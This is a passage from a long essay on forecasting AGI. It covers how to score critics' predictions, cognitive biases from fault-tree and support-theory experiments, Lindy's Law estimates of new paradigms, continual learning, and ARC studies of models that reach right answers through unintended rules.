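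The question doesn't mention a date or ask about new methods. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years from an approach nobody was using yet. It is also unclear what "current approaches" included. Reasoning models had been available for about six months when the report came out, and respondents may have disagreed about whether more reinforcement learning counted as scaling up or as something new.

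Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the report, told Live Science that current approaches all train large feedforward circuits, in which information passes through once from input to output. He said such circuits have to be enormous to represent some concepts. His objection applies to a particular method, and the proofs about transformers show that a chain of thought weakens this kind of objection.

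The sample may also have over-represented sceptics. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Armstrong on the study of AI predictions, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join the companies developing them. A mostly academic survey would then miss many of the optimists.

Another result bears on Marcus's claim. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. But "half" is hard to define for a neural network that writes Python.

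Other surveys ask about the capability directly. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked researchers in 2023 when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, without naming a method. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. The two surveys had different respondents, but their results don't contradict each other.

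### Scoring the method, the capability and the date separately

A single verdict on a critic mixes up claims that can have different outcomes. It would be better to score three separately:

- **Method.** Did the method fail, and for the reason the critic gave?
- **Capability.** Did the critic say that no method would work, and has one worked since?
- **Date.** Did the capability arrive when the critic said it would, or stay out of reach for as long as the critic said?

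The scorer should use the critic's words from the time and write "not made" for any claim the critic didn't make. A critic who said only that one method would fail then loses no points when another method succeeds. The argument about whether o3 is an LLM affects only the method score. A forecast that no AI system would reach 80% on ARC by the end of 2024 would have been wrong whether or not o3 is an LLM.

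Here is how Dreyfus's 1965 paper scores:

| Claim | What Dreyfus wrote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The AI programs of the day would stall, partly because they couldn't handle ambiguity and context. | Right about language, mostly wrong about chess |
| Capability | Nothing could be done directly towards intelligent machines, and in the long run researchers should think about non-digital ones. | Wrong, since digital computers now translate, hold conversations and prove theorems |
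| Date | "The boundary may be near", with no year. | Right about language for decades, wrong about chess |

His claim that nothing could be done directly was doubtful even then, because Rosenblatt was already experimenting with perceptrons. Armstrong and colleagues also credit him with predicting that decent chess programs were a long way off, but MacHack beat him at chess in 1967. Someone who prefers Muehlhauser's reading could change the capability score to "not made" and keep the other two scores.

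Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, would score better. In a 1961 discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, Shannon said that translation and pattern recognition "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". He imagined one whose components worked together in groups, with no single component doing a job that anyone could easily describe. This is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve networks within a decade or two, which was also right. His main mistake was to expect a different type of computer, since neural networks run on digital ones.

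## Why do forecasters overlook other methods?

Newcomb, Rutherford and Dreyfus each argued in detail against one way of doing something and said much less about the alternatives. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this pattern since the 1970s. When people are shown an incomplete list of possibilities and asked how likely it is that the answer isn't on the list, their estimates are usually too low. This bias probably explains part of the forecasters' error, but a forecaster without it would still have missed many of the methods that worked.

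### A car that won't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment using a fault tree, a diagram that shows the ways a system can fail. Their tree showed why a car might not start. It had six branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, with specific causes listed under each, and a seventh for all other problems. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and to divide the trips among the branches.

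Two other groups of students saw a tree with three of the six main branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. A student who fully allowed for the missing branches would have moved their share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers, shown here as percentages:

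| Branch | Full tree | First pruned tree | Second pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | missing |
| Ignition | 14.4 | missing | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | missing |
| Mischief | 5.1 | missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct share for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

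The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. That result is closer to a capability forecast, where forecasters list ways to succeed and judge whether any of them will work.

The researchers repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Mechanics who saw the first pruned tree put 21.5% on other problems, but the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied it should have been 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics reached about half the correct share and the students only 30% of it. However, the groups of 13 and 16 mechanics were too small to draw much of a conclusion from the difference.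 A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

The simplest explanation is that people don't think of what they can't see. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations. One was ambiguity, since someone might count a corroded cable as a battery problem if the tree has no better place for it. The other was credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes. This would often be reasonable, because a competent engineer's list is evidence about what usually goes wrong.

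*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* suggests that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. An equal share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, which is 1.75 times as much. The students' figure for other problems rose by a similar factor, 1.8, with the first pruned tree. But it rose by a factor of 2.9 with the second, and the mechanics' figure rose by a factor of 3.6, so equal shares can't be the whole explanation. If they are part of it, a survey that offers "neural networks" and "any other method" will get a higher figure for other methods than one that splits neural networks into six kinds.

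### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general theory of such judgements in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

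P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a vague description into specific possibilities, called unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose a forecaster has ruled out the main method for some capability. "Another method will work by 2040" has a support of 2 and "nothing will work by 2040" has a support of 8, so the forecaster gives another method a 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, chance. A colleague then asks about three specific alternatives, whose supports of 2, 1.5 and 1 add up to 4.5. The estimate rises to 4.5 ÷ 12.5, or 36%, though the forecaster has learned nothing about any of them.

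In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average put 50% on the last. The other half saw a list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They put a total of 69% on those three and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". They gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

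Doctors might judge a diagnosis more likely when it is named because naming it suggests that somebody considers it plausible. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this explanation with a case that had only two possible outcomes. They asked some medical students for the chance that a heart patient would survive a hospital stay and others for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If being asked about an outcome made it seem more likely, the total should have been higher.

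Unpacking doesn't always make estimates more accurate. The same researchers divided the heart patient's future into four periods and asked a different group of specialists how likely he was to die in each one. The average estimates added up to 164%, and all four were higher than the rates in the medical literature. A forecaster who considers new methods one at a time could overestimate them in the same way. Unpacking can also lower an estimate. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found this in six studies, especially when people already had the details in mind. Their explanation is that a longer description is harder to process, and people take the difficulty as a sign that the event is unlikely. Experts who already know the alternatives may therefore gain less from a list than the car experiment suggests.

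### The chance that at least one method works

People also misjudge the chance that at least one of several known possibilities will happen. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel, a daughter of the Bar-Hillel who criticised machine translation, showed this in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973) by asking people to choose between gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
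| Draw a red marble once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

The players put each marble back before drawing again. Most people preferred the first gamble to the second, and the second to the third, so they chose the worse gamble both times. The usual explanation is that they start from the chance on a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't adjust it enough. The odds of winning the gambles are so close that these choices show the direction of the error but not its size.

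A capability that any of several unlikely methods could produce resembles the third gamble, so people should tend to underestimate its chances. But each method resembles the first gamble, because it usually works only if several steps all succeed. People overestimate that kind of chance. The two errors push a technology forecast in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the experiment which is larger.

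### How much of this applies to technology forecasts?

The psychologists knew which branches they had removed from the tree, so they could work out the correct answer. Nobody in 1933 could have done the same for sources of nuclear energy, because nobody knew that uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

Many critics also considered the method that later worked but underestimated it, which is a different mistake from forgetting it. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel discussed learning machines, and Levy and Murnane discussed neural networks. Newcomb's case fits the experiments better, because he left out the petrol engine.

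The error found in the fault-tree experiments can also make forecasts too optimistic. Someone listing the obstacles to a new technology will probably leave some out, as the students did with causes of a breakdown. Slovic and colleagues were mainly interested in errors of this kind. They mention the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. Bhabha's forecast for fusion and Simon's for chess were too optimistic. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect experts to say "impossible" too often overall.

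The evidence that experts are overconfident applies more directly. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the ranges contained it. If the ranges had been well judged and the engineers' errors independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time, though engineers with similar training probably make similar errors. Their task was easier than most technology forecasts, since it involved a known material and a result they could soon check.

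### Theories nobody had thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford found a similar pattern in the history of science. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, describes it as a problem for eliminative inference, in which someone accepts a conclusion after excluding all its competitors. This works only if they have considered every serious competitor. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

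Stanford argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that other scientists later adopted, even though, as Votsis summarises it in a review, the evidence of the day supported those theories about as well as the theories they accepted. One of Stanford's examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that each part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and produce the same part in the offspring. He assumed that a parent's nose must cause the child's nose. Stanford argues that Darwin never considered that both noses could come from the same inherited material.

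Stanford inferred that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, and that we should therefore doubt that their most fundamental theories are true. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes his explanation that human faculties are "not well-suited to exhausting" the space of serious theories.

A main objection, noted in Sample's *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, is that past scientists had particular reasons for missing the later theory. Darwin, for instance, wrote before biologists understood what chromosomes do. If he missed the later theory because he lacked that evidence, his failure is weak evidence about scientists who have it. Sample proposes using Stanford's cases to ask what we should expect of scientists, including how hard they should look for alternatives.

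This objection helps a defender of current theories more than it helps a forecaster. Szilard had a good excuse for not naming uranium in 1933, since the crucial experiment was five years away. But anyone who took his failure to find a suitable element as proof that none existed would have been wrong.

Stanford's argument is also weaker for technology than for science. Heredity works somehow, so there was a correct theory for biologists to find. But a capability may be impossible by any method, as perpetual motion is. A long record of overlooked theories therefore doesn't show that there is an overlooked method for a particular capability.

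### Missing a method without being biased

Experts know most about methods that already exist. In 1940 a radio engineer could have explained in detail why nobody would fit a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but could have said nothing useful about the transistor, which Bell Labs demonstrated in 1947. It would have been a mistake to treat the limits of vacuum tubes as limits on all future electronics, though the engineer would not have been biased in describing only vacuum tubes.

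In AI, even knowledge of an existing method can quickly become outdated. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini had studied language models for years before writing *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). Until about 2021, he thought that training a model to predict the next piece of text could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He now thinks that limits like this were "more like assumptions that we've made about the world" than laws of nature. His prediction was wrong largely because developers built bigger models of the same kind, so looking harder for other methods would not have corrected it. Carlini still expects something to stop language models from improving exponentially, but says he has no idea what it will be.

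A method's failure also changes what people work on next. Suppose 100 researchers want some capability, with 90 working on the main method and 10 on alternatives. Assume that a workable alternative exists and that each year of one researcher's work has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The outlook for the next ten years depends on what happens after the main method fails:

| After the failure | Researchers on alternatives | Chance of success in ten years |
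|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes method | 10 | 10% |
| 60 people switch to alternatives | 70 | 50% |
| Funders leave and 2 people remain | 2 | 2% |

A forecast made before the failure will be close to the first row if it assumes people will keep working on the same things. The example is simplified, because early researchers may find the easy ideas first and newcomers may duplicate one another's work. But both kinds of movement have happened. Many fusion groups switched to the tokamak, and translation researchers moved from rules to statistics. After the ALPAC report, however, American funders largely abandoned machine translation.

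It is harder to tell how much a recent failure contributed to the development of reasoning models. Carlini recalls people saying in 2024 that language models had reached a plateau, shortly before OpenAI and DeepSeek showed how much reinforcement learning could improve them. But OpenAI had been working on step-by-step reasoning since at least 2023, so the talk of a plateau can't have started that work.

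Funding can also fall after a success. Carlini points out that NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after 1958, then fell by half within about five years and never recovered. NASA landed twelve people on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and nobody had landed there again when he wrote in 2025. Someone in the 1960s who understood rockets perfectly could still have got the next fifty years wrong by assuming that the funding would continue.

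## How much should the failure of one method lower a forecast?

When a method fails, a forecaster has to work out how much of the forecast depended on it. Assigning rough probabilities to the alternatives can help, as long as they include methods the forecaster hasn't listed, which people tend to underrate. The reason for the failure also matters, because it may apply to the alternatives too.

### Combining the chances

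Suppose method i has a chance pᵢ of producing a capability by some date. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) and so on. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply these together". One of the terms should stand for methods nobody has thought of yet.

Suppose three known methods have a 40%, 20% and 10% chance of working, and unknown methods together have a 15% chance. The chance that all of them fail is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 37%, so the chance of success is 63%. If the first method then fails, the chance of success falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or 39%. That is a large drop, but a critic who assumed that the first method was the only one would have lowered the forecast to zero.

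The 0.15 is the hardest number to defend, and it should depend on how many years the forecast covers. If 0.15 is right for ten years and the chance stays the same in each later decade, the probability rises to 0.28 over twenty years and 0.48 over forty.

### When the methods share an obstacle

Methods for the same capability are rarely independent. Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, recalls that most scientists first expected controlled fusion to be not much harder than controlled fission, but then found instabilities that would affect any known magnetic container. Anyone who had counted three magnetic designs as three independent chances of success would have been too confident.

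If there is a 30% chance of an obstacle that defeats every method, including the unknown ones, and each method's overall chance stays the same, the first method's 0.4 must come entirely from the 70% of cases without the obstacle. Its chance in those cases is therefore 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 0.57, and the other methods' chances are 0.29, 0.14 and 0.21. At least one method works in 79% of those cases, so the starting forecast is 0.7 × 0.79, or 56%. This is lower than 63% because the methods now tend to fail together.

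Now suppose the first method fails and nobody knows why. It had a 60% chance of failing, and the shared obstacle accounted for 30 of those 60 points. The chance that the obstacle exists therefore rises from 30% to 50%. If it doesn't exist, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the remaining methods works, so the forecast falls to 0.5 × 0.52, or 26%.

If engineers instead trace the failure to a problem that only the first method has, and that would have stopped it with or without the shared obstacle, they have learned nothing about whether that obstacle exists. The chance that it does stays at 30%, and the forecast is 0.7 × 0.52, or 36%.

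| What the forecaster learns | Independent methods | 30% chance of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 63% | 56% |
| First method fails for a reason of its own | 39% | 36% |
| First method fails, nobody knows why | 39% | 26% |
| First two methods fail, nobody knows why | 24% | 14% |

An unexplained failure should lower a forecast more if the method had looked promising. If the first method's starting chance had been 0.6 instead of 0.4, its failure would raise the chance of a shared obstacle to 75% and lower the forecast to 13%. If the methods were independent, how promising the failed one had looked would not affect the forecast.

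Many real obstacles affect only some of the methods on the list. The electrical repulsion that hindered Rutherford's protons would have let a forecaster cross out every other positively charged particle at once, but not the neutron, which has no charge.

When someone removes a shared obstacle, several methods may succeed at about the same time. Ayres gives the example of steel, which required furnaces hotter than about 1,540°C to make in bulk. Nobody could reach that temperature on a large scale until the 1850s, when Henry Bessemer in England and William Kelly in America both did so by blowing air through molten iron. Siemens and Martin soon found another way.

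### Trends that outlast a method

A forecaster can also avoid listing methods by plotting the best performance that any technology has achieved each year at a function such as computing, measured in calculations per second per dollar, and extending the line. A single technology often improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. An envelope curve is the line that runs along the outside of successive S-curves.

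Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT studied information technology in this way in 2006. Their 2008 paper, *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, extended the work to energy, using more than a hundred years of data on storing, transporting and transforming it. Performance grew roughly exponentially in both fields, by 19–37% a year in information technology (doubling every two to four years) and by 3–13% a year in energy technology (doubling every six to 23 years). Koh and Magee found no jumps when one technology replaced another and no clear levelling off.

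Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling, is the best-known trend of this kind. In the talk *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) pointed out that computing performance had already been growing at a similar rate for about fifty years, most of them before chips existed. Magee also fitted an S-curve to Gordon Moore's original data. The curve levelled off below 10,000 components, but chips had about a billion by 2008, so the early data contained very little information about where the limit was.

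Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated how wrong such forecasts tend to be, using cost data for 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus random shocks that accumulate. In the simplest version of this model, the typical error in a forecast τ years ahead, based on m years of data, is

yearly shock × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

The second term accounts for the error in estimating the trend from limited data. With yearly shocks of 20% and ten years of data, a forecast ten years ahead is typically off by a factor of about 2.4, and one twenty years ahead by a factor of 4.7.

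Even with an accurate trend, a forecaster can't predict when a capability will arrive without knowing what level it requires. Ayres notes that heating a furnace to 1,350°C instead of 1,300°C brought little benefit, while going from 1,500°C to 1,550°C made large-scale steelmaking possible. For AGI, nobody knows which score on which test would correspond to the 1,540°C threshold.

### When the trends break

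Some trends stop because of physics. The power an aircraft needs rises sharply near the speed of sound, and airliners have cruised at around 900 km/h since the late 1950s. Engineers had once assumed that aircraft would keep getting faster as engines got more powerful.

Other trends break because the measure has an upper limit. Ayres had defended envelope curves in the late 1960s, but in *Turning point* (2006) he argued that most of the gains in the efficiency of American energy conversion had come before 1970. Efficiency can't exceed 100%, so this trend had to slow eventually. Koh and Magee found no levelling off, but this doesn't contradict Ayres, because Magee prefers measures such as watts per kilogram, which have no built-in limit.

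A new method can also break a trend upwards, as AlphaGo did with the trend in Go that Bostrom had extended.

People can also think a trend has broken when it hasn't. In 1987 Ayres wrote that progress in chess programs had slowed and that they were still clearly weaker than the best players. MacHack had a rating of about 1,500 in 1967, and a program called Belle reached about 2,250 in 1983. A straight line through those two ratings reaches Kasparov's level of roughly 2,800 around 1995, two years before Deep Blue beat him.

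The long trends probably make progress look more reliable than it is. Researchers can collect a hundred years of data only for functions that engineers kept improving, so the trends are unlikely to include abandoned technologies.

### A 25% chance within three years

Critics of LLMs often say that AGI will need a new paradigm, meaning a basic method as different from LLMs as LLMs are from what came before. Some people conclude from this that AGI must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputed this conclusion in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026. He estimated a 25% chance of an advance as large as the LLM within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) within five years.

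The estimate uses Lindy's Law, the rule that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Here, what has lasted is the wait since the last big advance. Alexander dates the LLM to the transformer in 2017, so the wait had lasted nine years. If t₀ is the wait so far, the chance that the total wait will exceed t years is

S(t) = t₀ ÷ t

For a 25% chance that the wait has ended, S(t) must be 0.75. That gives t = 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12 years in total, or three more. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, t is 16 ÷ 0.75, or about 21 years, so a little over five more. The same formula gives the rest of the forecast:

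| Chance that the advance has arrived | As large as the LLM | As large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 more years | 5 more years |
| 50% | 9 more years | 16 more years |
| 75% | 27 more years | 48 more years |
| 90% | 81 more years | 144 more years |

Alexander remarks that people who expect LLMs to become AGI think it will take about three to five years. If those are their central estimates, they should be compared with nine to sixteen years, which is still much sooner than "far away" but later than the late 2020s.

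The formula assumes that the present is a random moment in the wait. If so, 2026 has a 25% chance of falling in the last quarter of the wait, which would mean the nine years so far are at least three quarters of the total. The astrophysicist Richard Gott made this argument famous. *Against the Copernicans* (Brian, 2007), a post that opposes the argument, gives the general version of the formula.

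Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, derives the same formula without treating the present as a random moment. Suppose big advances arrive at a constant rate of k per year, but nobody knows k and every value from 0 to K is equally likely. For a known k, the chance of waiting longer than t years is e^(−kt). Averaging over all the values of k gives

(1 − e^(−Kt)) ÷ Kt

The e^(−Kt) term soon becomes negligible, leaving 1 ÷ Kt. Dividing this by its value at t₀ gives t₀ ÷ t. The expected wait gets longer as time passes because each year without an advance is evidence that k is small.

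### How good are the assumptions?

Ord points out that the long tail depends on k possibly being almost zero. Suppose a forecaster is sure that advances this large come at least once every 50 years on average. The chance of waiting more than 81 years then falls from 10% to 2%, while the chance of an advance within three years rises only from 25% to 29%. The short-term forecast, which Alexander uses, is therefore much less sensitive to this assumption than the tail is.

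Lindy's Law also does not account for earlier advances. Alexander lists neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer network in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. Based on four advances in about 70 years, the chance of another within three years is 16%. Based on the two since 2010, it is 31%. The 25% estimate lies between these, so it is a reasonable rough figure.

Breakthroughs can be hard to date because their importance may not be clear at first. In 2017 the transformer was mainly a better translation system, and few people could have known that it would lead to ChatGPT. The next advance of that size might already be in a 2024 paper that nobody regards as a breakthrough, in which case it only needs to be developed.

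A more serious problem is that an advance as large as the LLM might not supply what AGI needs. An even chance that it does would lower the 25% to about 12%. Developers also need time to turn the advance into a working system. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, though Alexander argues that most of that time went into scaling up and that companies now have the computing power.

Alexander expects the growing number of AI researchers to make up for the easiest ideas being gone. Magee's figures are some reason for caution. Drug companies spent about $51 billion on research in 2004 and chipmakers about $28 billion, but by Magee's measures drugs were improving by less than 1% a year and chips by 35%.

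### What might be missing from LLMs

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks LLMs lack continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills while working. A person in a new job may keep improving for years, but an LLM's weights normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns on the job has to fit into the text it is working with.

Byrnes argues that a model can't acquire this ability by imitating people who learn. Suppose, for example, that a network with fixed weights reads the records of AlphaGo Zero's early games and has to predict how AlphaGo Zero will play after millions more. The network would somehow have to reproduce the effect of all of AlphaGo Zero's weight changes over those games without changing its own weights.

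This reason is fairly precise and applies only to systems with fixed weights. In the worked example, it would be a failure with a known, peculiar cause. Byrnes expects another method, closer to how the brain learns, to produce advanced AI, and he doesn't conclude that advanced AI is far away. He thinks that once this method does anything impressive, it may need at most 30 person-years of further research to far surpass people.

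That conflicts with another of Alexander's arguments, that a new paradigm would probably start where LLMs stop and continue at the same rate. The smooth trends Koh and Magee found support Alexander. A weak early version of the new method would probably appear first, and developers could combine it with LLMs. The history of Go gives Byrnes some support, since in three years programs went from needing a four-stone handicap against a professional to beating Lee Sedol.

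Researchers are already working on the missing ability. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a model that can adjust its own weights. They damaged the model and had it repair itself, and larger models did this better. Downes thinks the paper might come to be seen as a turning point. But restoring a lost ability is easier to check than learning a new profession over several months, so the test doesn't address much of Byrnes's argument.

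Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he thinks LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable". Sequoia is an investment firm and Sutton has a company to promote, so these statements are better evidence that capable people are working on continual learning than that they will succeed.

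Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, also expects a different method to reach human-level AI. He proposes training networks on video and other data from the physical world to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, instead of every word or pixel. In 2024 he said getting this to work would take years, if not a decade. So he rejects LLMs as a route to human-level AI but does not put the goal in the distant future.

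One of LeCun's arguments against LLMs relies on the same independence assumption as the formula at the start of this section. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each token, the chance that its whole answer is correct is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from them. Reasoning models often go back and correct their mistakes, which is partly why long chains of thought improve their answers.

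### Patel's change of mind

In early 2026, Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Chollet, thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel repeated that current models lack basic learning abilities, and said that GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but could not do his video editor's job. But he had changed his estimate of how quickly AI systems will find the missing methods. In the formula, he raised the chances of the alternatives, including the unknown ones, and kept his assessment of the limits of today's models the same.

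His main evidence is mathematics, where AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven with a million-dollar reward) in 2026. He also cites the independent evaluator METR, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up.

If the search for new paradigms also went twice as fast, three years would count as six. Alexander's formula would then give 1 − 9 ÷ 15, or 40%, instead of 25%.

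The search may not speed up that much, because finding a paradigm is not a well-scoped task. Patel quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions" in mathematics. Patel replies that AI research depends less on such questions, because much of its progress comes from combining known ideas and checking whether the result trains better. He gives the transformer as an example. Researchers were already using attention before 2017, and a friend of his at an AI company thinks someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

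Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, argues that AI can improve a score by trial and error, but somebody first has to define a score that captures the ability and that a system can't cheat. If she's right, this would affect LLMs and many of the methods that might replace them, so it should lower the forecast more than the problem of fixed weights does. Patel answers that good general measures exist, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. This is plausible for games, but it's harder to see what the measure would be for running a company, where results take years and depend on many things besides the system's ability.

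Others who follow the field closely still disagree widely. In the debate that Patel introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil gives that about a 20% chance, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

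## When does the mechanism matter to a forecast?

Defining a capability by its results keeps a forecaster from repeating Newcomb's mistake, but it leaves out information. Two systems can get the same score on a test and still differ in what else they can do, how often they fail and what they cost. These differences usually come from how the systems work, so a forecaster who ignores the mechanism will make mistakes that a critic like Dreyfus might have avoided.

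### Right answers from the wrong rule

A high score may show a narrower capability than the one the forecast is about. A common reason is that the network has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the standard test but fails under harder conditions (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*). For example, a network might recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach.

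Changing the symbols in ARC puzzles can lower a model's score. Models normally receive these puzzles as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are only labels, so replacing them doesn't change the puzzle. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) swapped each digit for a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. In two runs on the first version of ARC, GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% with digits, compared with 63% and 67% with symbols.

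Beger and colleagues infer that training on ARC puzzles had taught the model to rely on the digits. Rows of punctuation could also be harder for a model to read, which may explain some of the drop. The model kept about four fifths of its score, so most of its ability did not depend on the digits.

In their main study, the researchers examined which rules models use when they get a puzzle right. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. Three models gave an answer and described their rule in words, and the researchers compared these rules with ones people had written in an earlier study. In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them as numbers and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right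 answer, but it could fail if someone numbered the colours differently.

| | Puzzles answered correctly | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

o3 answered correctly slightly more often than people did. If only correct answers with the intended rule count, o3's score drops to 55% and people's to about 67%, assuming that the 19% of human rules nobody could classify were like the rest.

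The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people saw coloured pictures and the models in the table got digits. People given digits might look for number tricks too, but nobody has tested this. When the models got pictures, o3 answered only 29% of the puzzles correctly but described the intended rule for 40%. So a score can understate as well as overstate what a model has worked out.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether five newer models, mostly at low reasoning effort, could use a rule in different ways. They had to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, make a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to an input. The models solved 63–89% of a public set of ARC puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five tests on 21–58% of them. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1–8%.

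These figures are less bad than they look, because a solver with an independent 80% chance on each test would pass all five only 33% of the time, and the researchers had no human results on the five tests for comparison. The inconsistency they found is more informative. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a rule and then got another test on the same puzzle wrong. On the public puzzles, only 21% of those wrong answers matched the output of the model's own program. In most of these cases, the model had stated the rule correctly but didn't follow it.

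There is also evidence that models form real abstractions. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles and examined the internal representations of models working on them. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had similar representations even when they looked different. However, the representations did not group puzzles by the broader ideas the test was built around, such as inside and outside. The best open model tested got 63% of individual test grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If the best open model's errors had been independent, it would have solved all ten on only about 1% of the puzzles. It had probably found the right rule for many puzzles, but it was still much less consistent than one would expect of someone who knew the rule.

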